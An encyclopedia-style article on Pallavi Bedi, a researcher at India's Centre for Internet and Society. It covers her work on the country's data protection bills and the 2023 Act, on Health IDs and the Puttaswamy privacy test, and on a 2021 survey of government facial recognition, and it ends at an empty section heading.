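# Pallavi Bedi: career and research at the Centre for Internet and Society, India

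## Training, career and post

Pallavi Bedi is an Indian lawyer who researches privacy and data protection at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru and New Delhi. Her publications, some written alone and others with colleagues, deal mostly with the personal data the Indian state collects through identity numbers, cameras and health records, and with which laws, if any, permit it to do so. She has worked on a comparison of the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019, a draft privacy law that the government later withdrew, with foreign law; a survey of government uses of facial recognition; and a study of digital health that drew on interviews with health workers. India had no general data protection law in force for most of the time while she was doing this work.

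### Education and posts

Krishna, in *CIS Team*, the organisation's staff page as of June 2024, lists Bedi as a Senior Researcher with two law degrees. The first, a BA, LLB (Hons) from the National Law Institute University in Bhopal, is a five-year undergraduate course, usually taken straight from school, that combines an arts degree with a professional law degree. The second is an LLM, a master's degree for law graduates, from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, a graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University in Massachusetts.

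Pallavi Bedi was posting documents on the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) website by February 2020, according to her author page there. She was a Senior Policy Officer in June 2021, according to the byline of *Pandemic technology takes its toll on data privacy*, a Deccan Herald article she wrote with her colleague Aman Nair. By June 2023, when she wrote for the news site The Quint, her title was senior researcher, and she still held it in November 2024. The latest CIS publication known to carry her name dates from March 2025.

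Her public biographies give no dates for her two degrees and no employer before CIS. They also leave out how she came to technology policy and whether she has changed jobs since. The Legal 500 profiles a Ms Pallavi Bedi, an energy and infrastructure lawyer in New Delhi who is a partner at Phoenix Legal and once worked in London, but she appears to be a different person.

### The Centre for Internet and Society

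CIS is small but works on many subjects, including access to technology for people with disabilities, copyright, open data, telecoms reform, privacy and cyber-security. Its staff include engineers, designers, social scientists and lawyers, and one team supports Wikimedia projects in Indian languages. According to a biography from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, the technology lawyer Malavika Jayaram helped to start the privacy programme in 2009. The programme was therefore about ten years old by the time Bedi was posting to the site.

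The Centre for Internet and Society says it works through collaboration and consultation, and combines research with advocacy and teaching. It openly aims to change regulation as well as study it. Since it has no regulatory power, its researchers have to persuade the people who do, and much of Bedi's output is in forms suited to persuading them.

Some of Bedi's work consists of comments on draft laws, which Indian ministries often publish with a deadline for responses. In January 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology invited comments on draft rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the 2023 Act), India's general data protection law. Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) reviewed the draft rule by rule in *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and feedback*. The draft required an organisation to tell affected people about any breach of their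 data, however trivial. Bedi and colleagues proposed that it report every breach to the regulator, the Data Protection Board, but tell individuals only when the breach was likely to put them at high risk. They also found that an organisation had to report what it had done to limit the damage from a breach but did not have to take any steps, so a company could comply by reporting that it had taken none. They warned that a laboratory belonging to Google or Meta might claim the exemption for research, and suggested conditions such as publishing the results.

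The government released the final Rules in November 2025 (Sukriti and Srivastava, 2026, *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy*). It is hard to tell whether a submission like this one changes anything, because a ministry can adopt a point without saying where it came from.

Bedi and Mohandas (2022) had commented on an earlier draft, the Data Protection Bill, 2021, in *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and recommendations*. A parliamentary committee had produced that draft by revising the 2019 Bill. Shweta Mohandas, a policy officer at CIS who works on artificial intelligence and privacy, often writes with Bedi.

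CIS researchers also hold discussions and publish what they hear. Bedi and Mohandas held three roundtables during 2024 with doctors, lawyers, academics, start-up staff and civil society groups for *Do We Need a Separate Health Data Law in India?* (2025). The participants did not agree on whether a separate law was needed. Some worried that the 2023 Act had dropped the category of "sensitive" personal data, which had given medical records extra protection in earlier drafts. Participants also raised objections to a new statute, pointing out that the 2023 Act had taken seven years to pass and that another law would need yet more time and staff. Health is also primarily a matter for India's states under the constitution, so a central health data regulator might leave it unclear who should deal with a complaint.

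In the Deccan Herald, Nair and Bedi wrote about the more than 70 COVID-19 apps that Indian authorities had launched in 2020. Citing a CIS report, they observed that Aarogya Setu, the central government's contact-tracing app, had attracted so much attention that most of the states' own apps escaped scrutiny. Aarogya Setu had no statutory basis, and they cited reports from Kulgam, a district of Jammu and Kashmir, that its data had reached the police. They also questioned whether the loss of privacy had brought much benefit, given that India had about 750 million internet subscribers in a population of some 1.3 billion. Two years later, in The Quint, Mohandas and Bedi wrote about an alleged leak from CoWIN, the government portal for COVID-19 vaccination, and called on the national computer emergency response team to publish its findings so that other institutions could check for the same weakness.

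### Establishing who wrote what

The CIS website does not reliably show who wrote what. Bedi's author page lists the latest content "created by this user", which means what she posted. It has nine entries, the latest from July 2022. Six are dated 21 February 2020 and concern the 2019 Bill. The page omits the health data report that Bedi and Mohandas published under both their names in February 2025. Dates on the site can also be misleading. CIS's copy of the Nair and Bedi article is dated 31 December 2020, more than five months before the newspaper published it.

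The byline or credits inside a document are the better evidence of Bedi's role, and they sometimes show a smaller one. *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024), a CIS report on medical data in India, lists six people under research and writing. It credits Bedi with research support and review, so its findings are not hers. By contrast, she is one of five people named on the 2025 comments on the draft rules, which CIS submitted as an organisation.

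### Aadhaar, notifications and the Puttaswamy test

Much of this work assumes some knowledge of Indian law and Aadhaar that readers elsewhere may not have. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes Aadhaar as a unique identification number issued by the Indian government. The number has twelve digits (Mohandas, 2024, *Privacy, Policy and Preparedness and the Road Towards India’s Digital Health Ecosystem*), and the government links it to the holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Using the same number for a person across many services is convenient for administrators and makes it easier to combine records that different offices hold for different reasons.

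People could register for vaccination on CoWIN with any of seven identity documents, so Aadhaar was officially optional, though the press reported that some vaccination centres insisted on it. *Health IDs* (Bedi, 2021) discusses other press reports, about people who used Aadhaar and then found a Health ID on their vaccination certificates. A Health ID is a 14-digit number that links a person's medical records, and the government's own policy required specific consent before anyone received one. These people said nobody had asked them. Bedi relied on journalists' reports and did not count cases herself, so her article supports the claim that this happened in many places but does not show how often.

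Her legal objection rests on the difference between a statute, which Parliament debates and votes on, and an executive notification, which the government issues without a vote. Statutes often authorise a ministry to settle dates, lists and technical details by notification, but the ministry must stay within what the statute allows. Bedi and her colleagues made a similar argument about the 2025 draft rules, saying that the ministry had no authority to reverse the 2023 Act by rule. The Act lets personal data leave India unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country, but they read the draft rule as allowing transfers only to countries on an approved list.

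A notification or policy with no statute behind it at all is in a worse position, because of a judgment of the Supreme Court. In August 2017 nine judges held in *Puttaswamy* that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the Constitution, as Madgula (2026), in *India’s DPDP Act*, recounts. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty. The right has limits, and Bedi sets out the conditions that the state must meet before it can restrict it:

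- a law must exist that permits the measure;
- the state must be pursuing a legitimate aim;
- the measure must be proportionate to that aim.

The state has to satisfy all of them. For the first, Bedi cites the Supreme Court's 2018 Aadhaar judgment, in which the court said that a valid law had to be passed by Parliament and that an executive notification could not justify an intrusion on the right.

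Suppose the health ministry issues a circular telling every pharmacy to photograph anyone who buys sleeping tablets and send the pictures to the police each night. The ministry wants to stop illegal resale. No Act of Parliament authorises the circular, so it fails without a court having to consider whether the plan is a good one. Now suppose Parliament passes an Act in the same terms. The measure then has a basis in law, and stopping illegal resale is a legitimate aim, so the remaining test is proportionality. A court would ask whether the photographs help to catch resellers, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gain justifies putting everyone who buys sleeping tablets in a police database. If pharmacists could simply keep a register of prescriptions for the police to inspect when they suspect a particular shop, the Act would probably fail too.

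Bedi argues that Health IDs fail the court's first condition, a basis in law, because the government was issuing them under a Health Data Management Policy, which is not a law. The argument is strong because anyone can check whether a statute exists. She slightly overstates the gap when she writes that digital health was operating without any data protection law. Rules from 2011 already covered sensitive personal data, including health data, as she and Mohandas acknowledge in their 2025 report. But those rules regulate how companies handle data and gave the government no authority to create a health identity scheme, so her main point still holds.

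Now that Parliament has passed the 2023 Act, critics can seldom argue that there is no law, and must instead show that the law permits too much. Bedi and her colleagues were already doing this in 2025, when they objected to a draft rule that let the government demand information from organisations holding personal data. They thought the power was too wide to be consistent with *Puttaswamy*, since the draft lacked safeguards of necessity and proportionality. They also objected that the government could order an organisation to keep a demand secret, although the section of the Act the rule relied on did not mention secrecy. They accepted that some demands might need to stay confidential, provided that somebody supervised the decision. Such arguments are harder to win than the one about Health IDs, because a court has to weigh security against privacy, and reasonable judges can differ on that.

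Under the 2023 Act, the government can still exempt entire agencies by notification, and for five years it can suspend any provision it chooses (Anandan, 2026, *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*). An agency's exemption can therefore now have a statutory basis even though Parliament never voted on exempting that agency. The Supreme Court is considering a constitutional challenge to these provisions, and the Act is due to take full effect on 13 May 2027.

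## Comparing India's data protection bills with foreign law

The government introduced the 2019 Bill in Parliament in December 2019. It revised a draft that a committee of experts under Justice B. N. Srikrishna had published in July 2018. The Bill borrowed several ideas from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. CIS responded in February 2020 with the six documents on Bedi's CIS author page. Two of them appear to be the same set of general comments.

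### The February 2020 documents

Amber Sinha, Elonnai Hickok, Bedi, Mohandas and Tanaya Rajwade wrote three of the five documents together. *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020) goes through the Bill clause by clause, usually ending each comment with a recommendation. *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (2020) gives their broader objections, and *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (2020) prints the Bill with their remarks set into the text. The three documents share their arguments, and none shows which author wrote which part.

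Bedi wrote the other two alone. *Divergence between the General Data Protection Regulation and the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (Bedi, 2020), which Sinha edited, puts European articles and Indian clauses in facing columns and notes how they differ. *Comparison of the Personal Data Protection Bill* (Bedi, 2020) also covers the California Consumer Privacy Act, which its title misnames the Consumer Protection Act. It consists mostly of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether people can have their data corrected. Bedi based these charts on a set by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank.

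The two documents Bedi wrote alone mostly just note differences, and the recommendations are in the joint comments. Those comments compare the Bill with the 2018 draft at least as often as with foreign law. This was probably a good tactic, because a government committee had written the 2018 draft, and a ministry may find it easier to restore a deleted sentence than to adopt one from European law.

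Bedi's comparison sometimes favoured the Bill over the GDPR. She found that the Bill, unlike the GDPR, gave people a right to see in one place every organisation that had received their data. She also thought the Bill's duty to design systems around privacy was wider than the GDPR's, because it lasted until an organisation deleted the data.

The yes-or-no charts are quick to read but can mislead. Bedi records that the GDPR and the Bill both let the state grant exemptions and that the Californian law did not, which makes California look strictest. But the Californian law binds only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, so government bodies there needed no exemption. Both the GDPR and the Bill also get a "no" on whether an organisation must tell people about a breach immediately. In her longer note, Bedi explains that a European company must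 itself warn people who face a high risk, whereas in India the regulator would have decided whether they were told.

Even the fuller tables need checking against their own figures. Bedi describes the GDPR's penalties as significantly higher than the Bill's, which is true only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum fine was the greater of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, and the greater of 150 million rupees (then a little under €2 million) or 4% under the Bill. Above €500 million, 4% is the larger figure under both, so the maximum was the same. Readers also could not tell from either text what fines a regulator would impose in practice, or whether it would have the staff to investigate.

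Comparing the Bill with the GDPR also assumes that the GDPR is a good model. Carnegie India's *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020) judges the same Bill by whether it balances privacy with innovation and productivity, and argues that the Bill does not deal correctly with privacy harms. Bedi's tables cannot show whether the GDPR is a good model, because they have no column for a rule's cost or how much harm it would prevent.

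### Government exemptions

Clause 35 allowed the central government to exempt any of its agencies from any or all of the Bill's provisions by written order. The government only had to be satisfied that this was "necessary or expedient" for India's sovereignty, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain offences against them. It would set the procedure, safeguards and oversight later, in rules.

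The GDPR also permits exemptions. Article 23 lets a member state restrict people's rights for national security, criminal investigations and other listed purposes, but only through legislation that contains safeguards against abuse, and only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Bedi correctly objects that the Indian government could act by order alone, and that the order would cover a whole agency, whatever it was doing with the data. But she is wrong to write that only the GDPR lists the grounds for an exemption, since her own table sets out the Bill's grounds too.

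The table also makes European law look stricter on intelligence agencies and the police than it is. Bedi's note does not mention that the GDPR excludes national security work that falls outside EU law, or that a separate directive covers the police.

The 2018 draft was therefore a better yardstick. It allowed agencies to process data for state security only if a law made by Parliament authorised it, they followed the procedure in that law, and the processing was necessary and proportionate. Sinha and colleagues wanted these conditions back. They also recommended that:

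- the Bill itself set out the procedure and safeguards;
- a judge review each exemption order in advance;
- exempt agencies still keep data secure, report breaches and undergo audits.

They pointed out that a committee already reviewed the government's phone-interception orders at least every two months, but clause 35 provided for no similar review. They also noted that clause 93, which listed the subjects on which the government could make rules, left out the oversight of exempt agencies, so it was unclear where the power to make the promised safeguards would come from.

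Their main constitutional argument was that clause 35 failed the first condition of the Puttaswamy test because it relied on executive orders. The government could answer that Parliament would have authorised those orders by passing clause 35. Their other argument is harder to answer. When a statute gives officials wide discretion, Indian courts expect it to guide how they use that discretion. Clause 35 did not specify the procedure, so a court could hardly tell whether a particular exemption was proportionate.

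There is a reasonable case for having some exemption. In *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act*, a commentary on the later Act, Arun argues that an unconditional right to privacy has no rational place in a world with terrorists, but thinks the Act fails to protect citizens from arbitrary state intrusion. CIS was not asking for an unconditional right either, so its position is closer to Arun's than it might seem.

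### The regulator's independence

The 2019 Bill would have created a Data Protection Authority with power over government departments as well as companies. Under clause 42, the central government would appoint its members on the advice of a selection committee made up entirely of government officials. The 2018 draft had proposed a committee of the Chief Justice or another Supreme Court judge, the Cabinet Secretary (India's most senior civil servant) and an outside expert. The 2019 Bill also dropped a guarantee that the government would not cut members' pay during their term. Clause 86 would have let the government give the Authority binding directions on state security and public order.

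Sinha and colleagues argued that control over pay and conditions gave the government effective control of the Authority. They proposed restoring the pay guarantee and the 2018 committee, adding one member each from business and civil society to that committee, and having a similar committee handle dismissals. They also wanted clause 86 deleted.

European law only partly supports these proposals. Article 53 of the GDPR lets a parliament, a government, a head of state or an independent body appoint the regulator, provided the procedure is transparent. A defender of clause 42 could argue that Europe allows ministers to choose the regulator, and that they ought to because they answer to Parliament for it. Article 52 is the stronger comparison. It forbids a regulator to take instructions from anybody, which is hard to reconcile with clause 86. Bedi's note does not cite Article 52, and her remark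 on appointments is about how many regulators a country may have. The same sentence appears under four consecutive headings, apparently through a copying error.

### The right to be forgotten

Clause 20, headed "Right to be forgotten", allowed people to stop an organisation from continuing to disclose their data, for example after they withdrew consent. An adjudicating officer first had to decide that their interests outweighed other people's freedom of expression and right to information. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people apply directly to the organisation, which must erase the data if one of the listed grounds applies, unless it has a legal reason to keep it.

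Bedi objected that clause 20 did not match its heading, because it restricted the disclosure of data but did not erase it. The Bill contained a separate right to erasure, but only for data that an organisation no longer needed. Sinha and colleagues suggested renaming clause 20 the "Right to Prevent Continuing Disclosures" and extending it to the removal of pages from search results. They also thought that one authority could not handle all the requests, and that organisations should be able to erase data themselves when people complained.

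According to the CIS comments, the Srikrishna committee chose to use an official because it wanted to avoid the "privatisation of regulation". Suppose a politician asks a news site to take down a report of an old fraud conviction. If the site risks a fine for refusing and nothing for agreeing, it will probably agree without considering voters' interest in the report. An independent officer would at least have to consider that interest. The committee's reasoning is much weaker for a shop's customer records, which the public has no interest in reading, so the delay that CIS predicted would have brought very little benefit there. A better clause might have treated published information and private records differently.

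### From the 2019 Bill to the 2023 Act

A joint parliamentary committee reported on the Bill in December 2021 and attached its own version. Bedi and Mohandas found that this version partly addressed some of the earlier objections. The committee added the attorney general and an independent expert to the panel that would select the regulator, but it let the government direct the regulator on all matters, not only on questions of policy. It specified in clause 35 that the procedure must be "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate". Bedi and Mohandas argued that this governed how an exempt agency handled data but did not test the reasons for exempting it. Several committee members dissented on the same clause, and one, Jairam Ramesh, set out the Puttaswamy conditions in his note.

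The government withdrew the Bill in August 2022. According to Common Cause's *What About Accountability?*, the government cited the committee's extensive changes. *The former Indian DPB, California's CCPA and the European GDPR*, a journal article comparing the same three laws for businesses, attributes the withdrawal to severe pushback from industry. Neither source attributes it to the objections of groups such as CIS.

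A much shorter draft followed in November 2022. Mohandas and Bedi (2023), in *Comments and recommendations to the Digital Data Protection Bill 2022*, found that it widened the exemptions and dropped the requirement of proportionality. They also criticised "deemed consent", a new term for using people's data without asking them, because the draft did not make clear whether people could withdraw it. Parliament passed the final version in August 2023, within a week of its introduction, as Mint's *We've Got Work to Do* recounts. The 2023 Act replaced the term with "certain legitimate uses" but still allowed data to be used without asking.

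The objection to clause 35 applies more strongly to section 17 of the Act, which lets the government exempt agencies. The grounds for exemption are much the same, but the government no longer has to be satisfied that an exemption is necessary or even expedient, and the section provides for no safeguards or oversight. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, says the Act and its rules give equal weight to individual rights and lawful data processing. That is hard to reconcile with section 17, because people have none of the Act's rights against an exempt agency.

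The Act made one of the changes CIS had requested for the regulator. It bars the government from reducing the pay of members of the Data Protection Board, which replaced the proposed Authority. But the central government still appoints the members, for renewable terms of only two years, so a member who wants to be reappointed has a reason to avoid offending it.

The dispute over clause 20 has largely lapsed. The Act has no right to be forgotten under that name. People can ask an organisation to erase their data without going to an adjudicating officer. The organisation must comply unless it still needs the data for the original purpose or a law requires it to keep the data. State bodies do not have to erase anything on request, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Unpacking India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* notes in its criticism of the Act.

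Bedi and her co-authors have written several times about the age at which people can consent to the use of their data. The GDPR sets it at 16 and lets countries lower it to 13, while every Indian version has used 18. Mohandas and Bedi criticised the 2022 draft for treating a five-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, and recommended considering a British code that adjusts protection to a child's maturity. By 2025 the Act had fixed the age, and Bedi and colleagues turned to the draft rules for checking a parent's consent. They warned that the checks assumed parents were skilled with technology, and that platforms might have to verify every user's age, which would end anonymous use. They suggested taking children's data out of the Act and passing a separate law on children's digital rights.

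CIS was also right to worry about the timetable. In 2020 Sinha and colleagues objected that the Bill contained no dates and left 25 matters to government rules and another 19 to the regulator. They cited a cyber fraud tribunal that was virtually defunct for years after its last chairperson retired in 2011. Mohandas and Bedi made the same complaint about the 2022 draft. After the 2023 Act passed, the government took 27 months to issue the final rules. The Act's provisions start in phases, although the Press Information Bureau called the issuing of the rules its "full operationalisation". The provisions creating the Board came first, while the right to erasure and most of the duties on organisations do not take effect until May 2027.

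## Surveying the state's use of facial recognition

While Parliament was considering the 2019 Bill, police forces, airports and schools in India were already using facial recognition, software that compares images of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. In *Facial Recognition Technology in India*, Hickok, Bedi and colleagues (2021) surveyed the government's systems and asked whether any law permitted them. CIS published the paper on 31 August 2021 with the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex in England.

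Bedi had three co-authors. Elonnai Hickok, who is listed first, had written about the oversight of surveillance for CIS since at least 2015. Aman Nair had written the Deccan Herald article on pandemic apps with Bedi that June. Amber Sinha was the executive director of CIS until June 2022 and led its research on civil liberties, according to IT for Change (2025). The paper does not show who wrote which part. Hickok and colleagues announced it on a CIS web page with a notice that views belong to their authors unless CIS states otherwise, so the paper's arguments are not an official CIS position.

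### From a face to a match score

Facial recognition software measures features in a photograph or video frame, such as the nose, eyes and lips, and the distances between them. It converts the measurements into a set of numbers called a face template, then compares this with stored templates and scores how likely two images are to show the same person. The software makes one comparison to verify an identity, for example between a traveller and their passport photograph, but searches a whole database to identify a stranger. Poor lighting, make-up, an awkward angle or a blurred picture can make the result less reliable.

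Facial recognition systems also need a threshold, the similarity score at which two faces count as a match. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but also flags more people they don't. Biometric Update's *Project Panoptic launches as facial recognition use by Delhi Police expands* reported in November 2020 that a police app in Delhi used a threshold of about 80%. The share of its matches that were correct could be higher or lower than 80%, because it also depends on whose faces were in the database and whose the police were searching for.

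Larger databases also produce more wrong matches. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. It would rarely make a mistake at a passport desk, where it compares each traveller with one photo. But the Indian government planned a national police database of 10 million images at first and eventually 50 million. Searching for one face would produce about 100 wrong matches among 10 million images and about 500 among 50 million.

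### The systems in the survey

Hickok and colleagues worked from newspaper reports, tender documents, government policies, ministers' answers in Parliament and a compendium from a policing awards scheme. They did not test any software or interview the police, and they do not explain how they chose their cases. Their survey is good evidence that many agencies had bought or announced facial recognition, but weaker evidence of how well the systems worked, since some descriptions come from documents meant to promote them.

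According to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Joint statement say no to Aadhaar based facial recognition for vaccination*, the Delhi Police first obtained its facial recognition software to reunite missing children with their families, a use the Delhi High Court had ordered. The system matched 10,617 children with missing-person cases from across the country, but the authorities had verified the identities of only 3,202 of them.

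In December 2019 the Indian Express reported that the police had used facial recognition at a rally held by the prime minister. A camera at the metal detector gates sent the faces of people entering to a control room for comparison with stored images. These included 2,000 images of terror suspects and a group of "miscreants", an undefined term. Another set contained 150,000 "history sheeters". The term usually means people with a police record, but the report's definition covered missing children as well as people accused of crimes. The police also searched for suspects using faces from protests they had filmed around the capital over several years.

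The police could add someone to the screening list for attending a protest. Protecting a prime minister in a crowd is an ordinary police task, and the screening might be easy to defend if the list contained only people who posed a threat. Nair and Bedi had criticised pandemic apps on similar grounds.

The largest project was the Automated Facial Recognition System. The National Crime Records Bureau, which is part of the home ministry, invited bids for it in mid-2019. The system would let police across the country search a central collection of faces drawn from passport, visa and police records and "any other image database available". It would also search video from public and private cameras. *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the tender as marking India's rapid move from targeted verification to mass identification.

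The bureau cancelled this tender in June 2020 and issued another. The new version ruled out integration with CCTV cameras, but it added images and videos from crime scenes and omitted the list of source databases. Hickok and colleagues objected that the government could now include any databases it liked. In their conclusions, they still criticise the system for relying heavily on CCTV, even though the new tender ruled out integration with the cameras.

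Some systems were open to people outside the police. In Mirzapur, a district of Uttar Pradesh, the public could use an app called Pehchaan to compare a face with a criminal database. Its documentation suggested that employers use it for background checks and that hotel owners upload their visitors' details. Someone wrongly matched could be refused a job or a room without any police officer having checked the match.

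The policy for Digi Yatra, an airport boarding system, was much more careful. It let passengers choose whether to take part and required the operator to delete their facial data within an hour of departure. The government could evidently write such limits, though these too were set by policy rather than statute.

### The case for police use

Indian officials defended the national system as a way to prevent and detect crime, find missing children and curb human trafficking, according to ISAS, the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. They also promised that the police would not use stored images arbitrarily.

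The best argument for facial recognition is its use in identifying missing children. Even if every unverified match in Delhi was wrong, the system helped identify more than 3,000 children, and officials could check a match before acting on it. Comparing photographs of missing children also intrudes on far fewer people than scanning a crowd.

The evidence on crime is more limited. A company representative quoted by Biometric Update said officers had used the Delhi app's facial recognition almost 5,000 times and resolved eight to ten cases, or about one for every 500 to 600 uses. That rate might be worthwhile because a search takes little effort, but the figures do not include how many people the police stopped or questioned because of a wrong match, so they do not establish whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

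Hickok and colleagues accept that facial recognition can be "a useful tool" for identifying people. They also report that Sweden's data protection authority allowed Swedish police to use the technology, reasoning that it identified offenders more effectively than officers could by eye. They mainly object to using it without rules.

### The legal argument

Their legal argument starts with the first condition of the Puttaswamy test, a basis in law. In July 2019 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued in a legal notice to the government that the national system had no statutory basis. The bureau replied that the cabinet had approved the system in a 2009 note, and that it needed no further authority. Hickok and colleagues answered that a cabinet note, like an executive notification, is not a statute and so fails this condition.

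The government might instead find its authority in an existing Act, so the authors examined the likely ones:

- The Information Technology Act, 2000 lets authorised agencies intercept, monitor and decrypt information held on computers.
- The Telegraph Act, 1885 lets agencies intercept communications.
- The Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973 lets the police demand documents and other items for an investigation.

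They concluded that the Information Technology Act might let the police obtain footage from existing cameras but could not justify installing cameras for facial recognition. They found it unclear whether comparing faces counted as "monitoring" under that Act or the Telegraph Act. They were more worried about the Code, because its wide wording might let the police gather images from many sources.

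The police could also rely on their general duties under state police Acts. An officer needs no special statute to look through an album of photographs for a suspect, and the police could argue that software does the same job faster. Hickok and colleagues mention these general powers but reply only that any use must still pass the Puttaswamy test. They could have said more about the difference in scale. An officer with an album cannot check everyone at a rally, so that possibility never arose under ordinary police powers.

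They describe an English case in which the High Court in 2019 upheld South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, finding that existing legislation and the force's published procedures gave enough protection. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020 because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The ruling does not bind Indian courts, but it suggests that general rules may be insufficient even where a data protection law is in force.

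The remaining conditions are a legitimate aim and proportionality. The authors argue that a court can hardly judge either when no law sets out what a system is for. The first national tender mentioned criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. The bureau later told the Internet Freedom Foundation that the system would primarily be used to identify unknown people and the dead. The tender did not restrict searches to serious offences or specify how long the police could keep images.

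They also cite the Supreme Court's ruling that the government could not require everyone to link their bank account to Aadhaar, because the rule treated the whole population as suspects. The comparison works well for cameras that scan every passer-by but poorly for a detective who searches police records for one suspect's face, and a court could reasonably treat the two differently. They are suitably cautious, writing that widespread use "may be regarded as disproportionate".

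### Unequal policing and software error

Hickok and colleagues warn that facial recognition could reinforce discrimination by the police. Muslims, Scheduled Castes (the official term for Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable) and Scheduled Tribes (recognised indigenous communities) made up about 39% of India's population. According to official statistics for 2015, they made up 55% of prisoners awaiting trial. On these figures, a member of one of these groups was nearly twice as likely as anyone else to be in prison awaiting trial. Hickok and colleagues also cite a survey in which nearly 38% of respondents believed that the police falsely accused Dalits of petty crimes.

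They say that these numbers show targeting by the police and the courts, which goes a little too far. Poverty could explain part of the gap, since people who cannot afford bail or a good lawyer stay in prison longer. The survey measured what people believed about the police and did not count false accusations. Still, one would expect both findings if the police did discriminate, and they are a good reason to check for discrimination before building a national database from police records.

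The prison figures do not show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups' faces, so the authors cite a 2018 test of Amazon's software by the American Civil Liberties Union. The software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress, a disproportionate share of them people of colour, with photographs of people who had been arrested. The authors recognise that results for one American product do not establish error rates for the programs used in India, and call for research into whether skin colour, region, religion or caste affects accuracy there.

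Unequal policing would cause harm even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. If the police photograph more people from one community, more of its members will be in the database, where each search may wrongly pick them out. Amnesty International similarly argues in *Facial Recognition Can Amplify Discriminatory Policing and Threaten the Right to Protest* that the technology can worsen discrimination even when it "works".

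### Recommendations

The main recommendation is a legal framework for facial recognition. Hickok and colleagues wanted it to:

- require each use to be necessary and proportionate;
- limit what a database is for and which other databases can connect to it;
- set periods for keeping and deleting images, with different rules for people who match and people who do not;
- create oversight bodies, audits, transparency reports and a means of redress;
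- require assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights;
- give people notice, meaningful forms of consent, access to their records and, outside defined exceptions, a right to opt out;
- define the statistical standard for a match, what officials may do after one, and how much weight it has as evidence.

They also asked for training for users, clearer information about how agencies build and search their databases, and public consultation that included under-represented communities. They wanted more research on accuracy, bias and the effects on people's rights and behaviour, and consistent rules for CCTV. Under Navi Mumbai's voluntary code, establishments were asked to keep footage for at least five days, while Karnataka's rules, which cover Bengaluru, required a 30-day backup.

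This is a moderate programme. The authors describe bans in San Francisco and other American cities but do not propose one for India, although they wanted rules for CCTV before the national system started. Some items would be hard to apply. A right to opt out makes sense at an airport but cannot extend to a police watchlist, so its effect would depend almost entirely on how Parliament wrote the exceptions. A single national match score would not work either, because companies' programs calculate scores differently. A limit on the rate of false matches, which testers could measure for each program, would be more useful.

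### Law and deployment since 2021

Parliament has since supplied part of the missing legal basis. The authors had thought that a draft law on collecting biometric data from prisoners and people summoned for questioning might be meant to support facial recognition. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 now lets the police photograph people they arrest and lets the National Crime Records Bureau keep the records for 75 years. This helps to justify a database of suspects but does not expressly authorise the police to scan the faces of a crowd.

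The 2019 data protection Bill treated facial images as sensitive data. Its clause 92 would have let the government prohibit the processing of kinds of biometric data it specified, unless a law permitted it. Hickok and colleagues thought this might force the police to obtain a proper legal basis for using facial recognition, provided the government did not exempt them. The 2023 Act contains no such clause.

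A separate law on artificial intelligence seems unlikely to fill the gap. Kazia and Kittane (2026) report in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* that the government does not foresee one. It has chosen guidelines based on seven principles, which put innovation ahead of restraint, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Guidelines may improve how agencies buy and test software, but they do not count as a law under the Puttaswamy test.

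Members of Parliament had paid the subject little attention by 2021. The survey found a series of questions about particular uses but no debate on the national system. Asked in February 2021 about the number of systems, police guidelines and accuracy, a minister replied that policing was a matter for the states and that the central government kept no such data. This was a weak answer, because the Delhi Police, one of the main users in the survey, reports to the central home ministry. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee presented a report on the wider subject of artificial intelligence, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*.

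Surveillance of protests remains disputed. In July 2026, the digital rights organisation SFLC.in (2026) issued a statement about protests around Jantar Mantar, a customary place for demonstrations in New Delhi. The statement cited citizens and media reports suggesting that the Delhi government had used a range of technologies to monitor everyone there continuously. If those reports are right, the authorities were watching people without first having a reason to suspect them, the practice that the 2021 paper found hardest to reconcile with proportionality.

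### Bedi's statements on artificial intelligence

Bedi has no known press comments on artificial intelligence in general or on India's AI governance guidelines. Mohandas, Amrita Sengupta and Anubha Sinha, but not Bedi, signed CIS's March 2025 response to the government's draft report on the guidelines.

Her fullest known statement on the subject is the 2021 paper she wrote with Hickok and two others. Besides asking for audits of the algorithms in police systems, they criticise attempts to infer character from faces. They discuss a 2016 paper in which Wu and Zhang said their program could tell convicted criminals from other people by their photographs with about 90% accuracy. Hickok and colleagues reply that a conviction is not an objective label. If police and courts are quicker to suspect people with a certain appearance, more of those people will have convictions, and a program trained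 on the results will learn the same prejudice. The objection is sound, but it applies to predicting who is a criminal, whereas the Indian systems in their survey were meant to identify people.

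## Interviewing health workers about digital health

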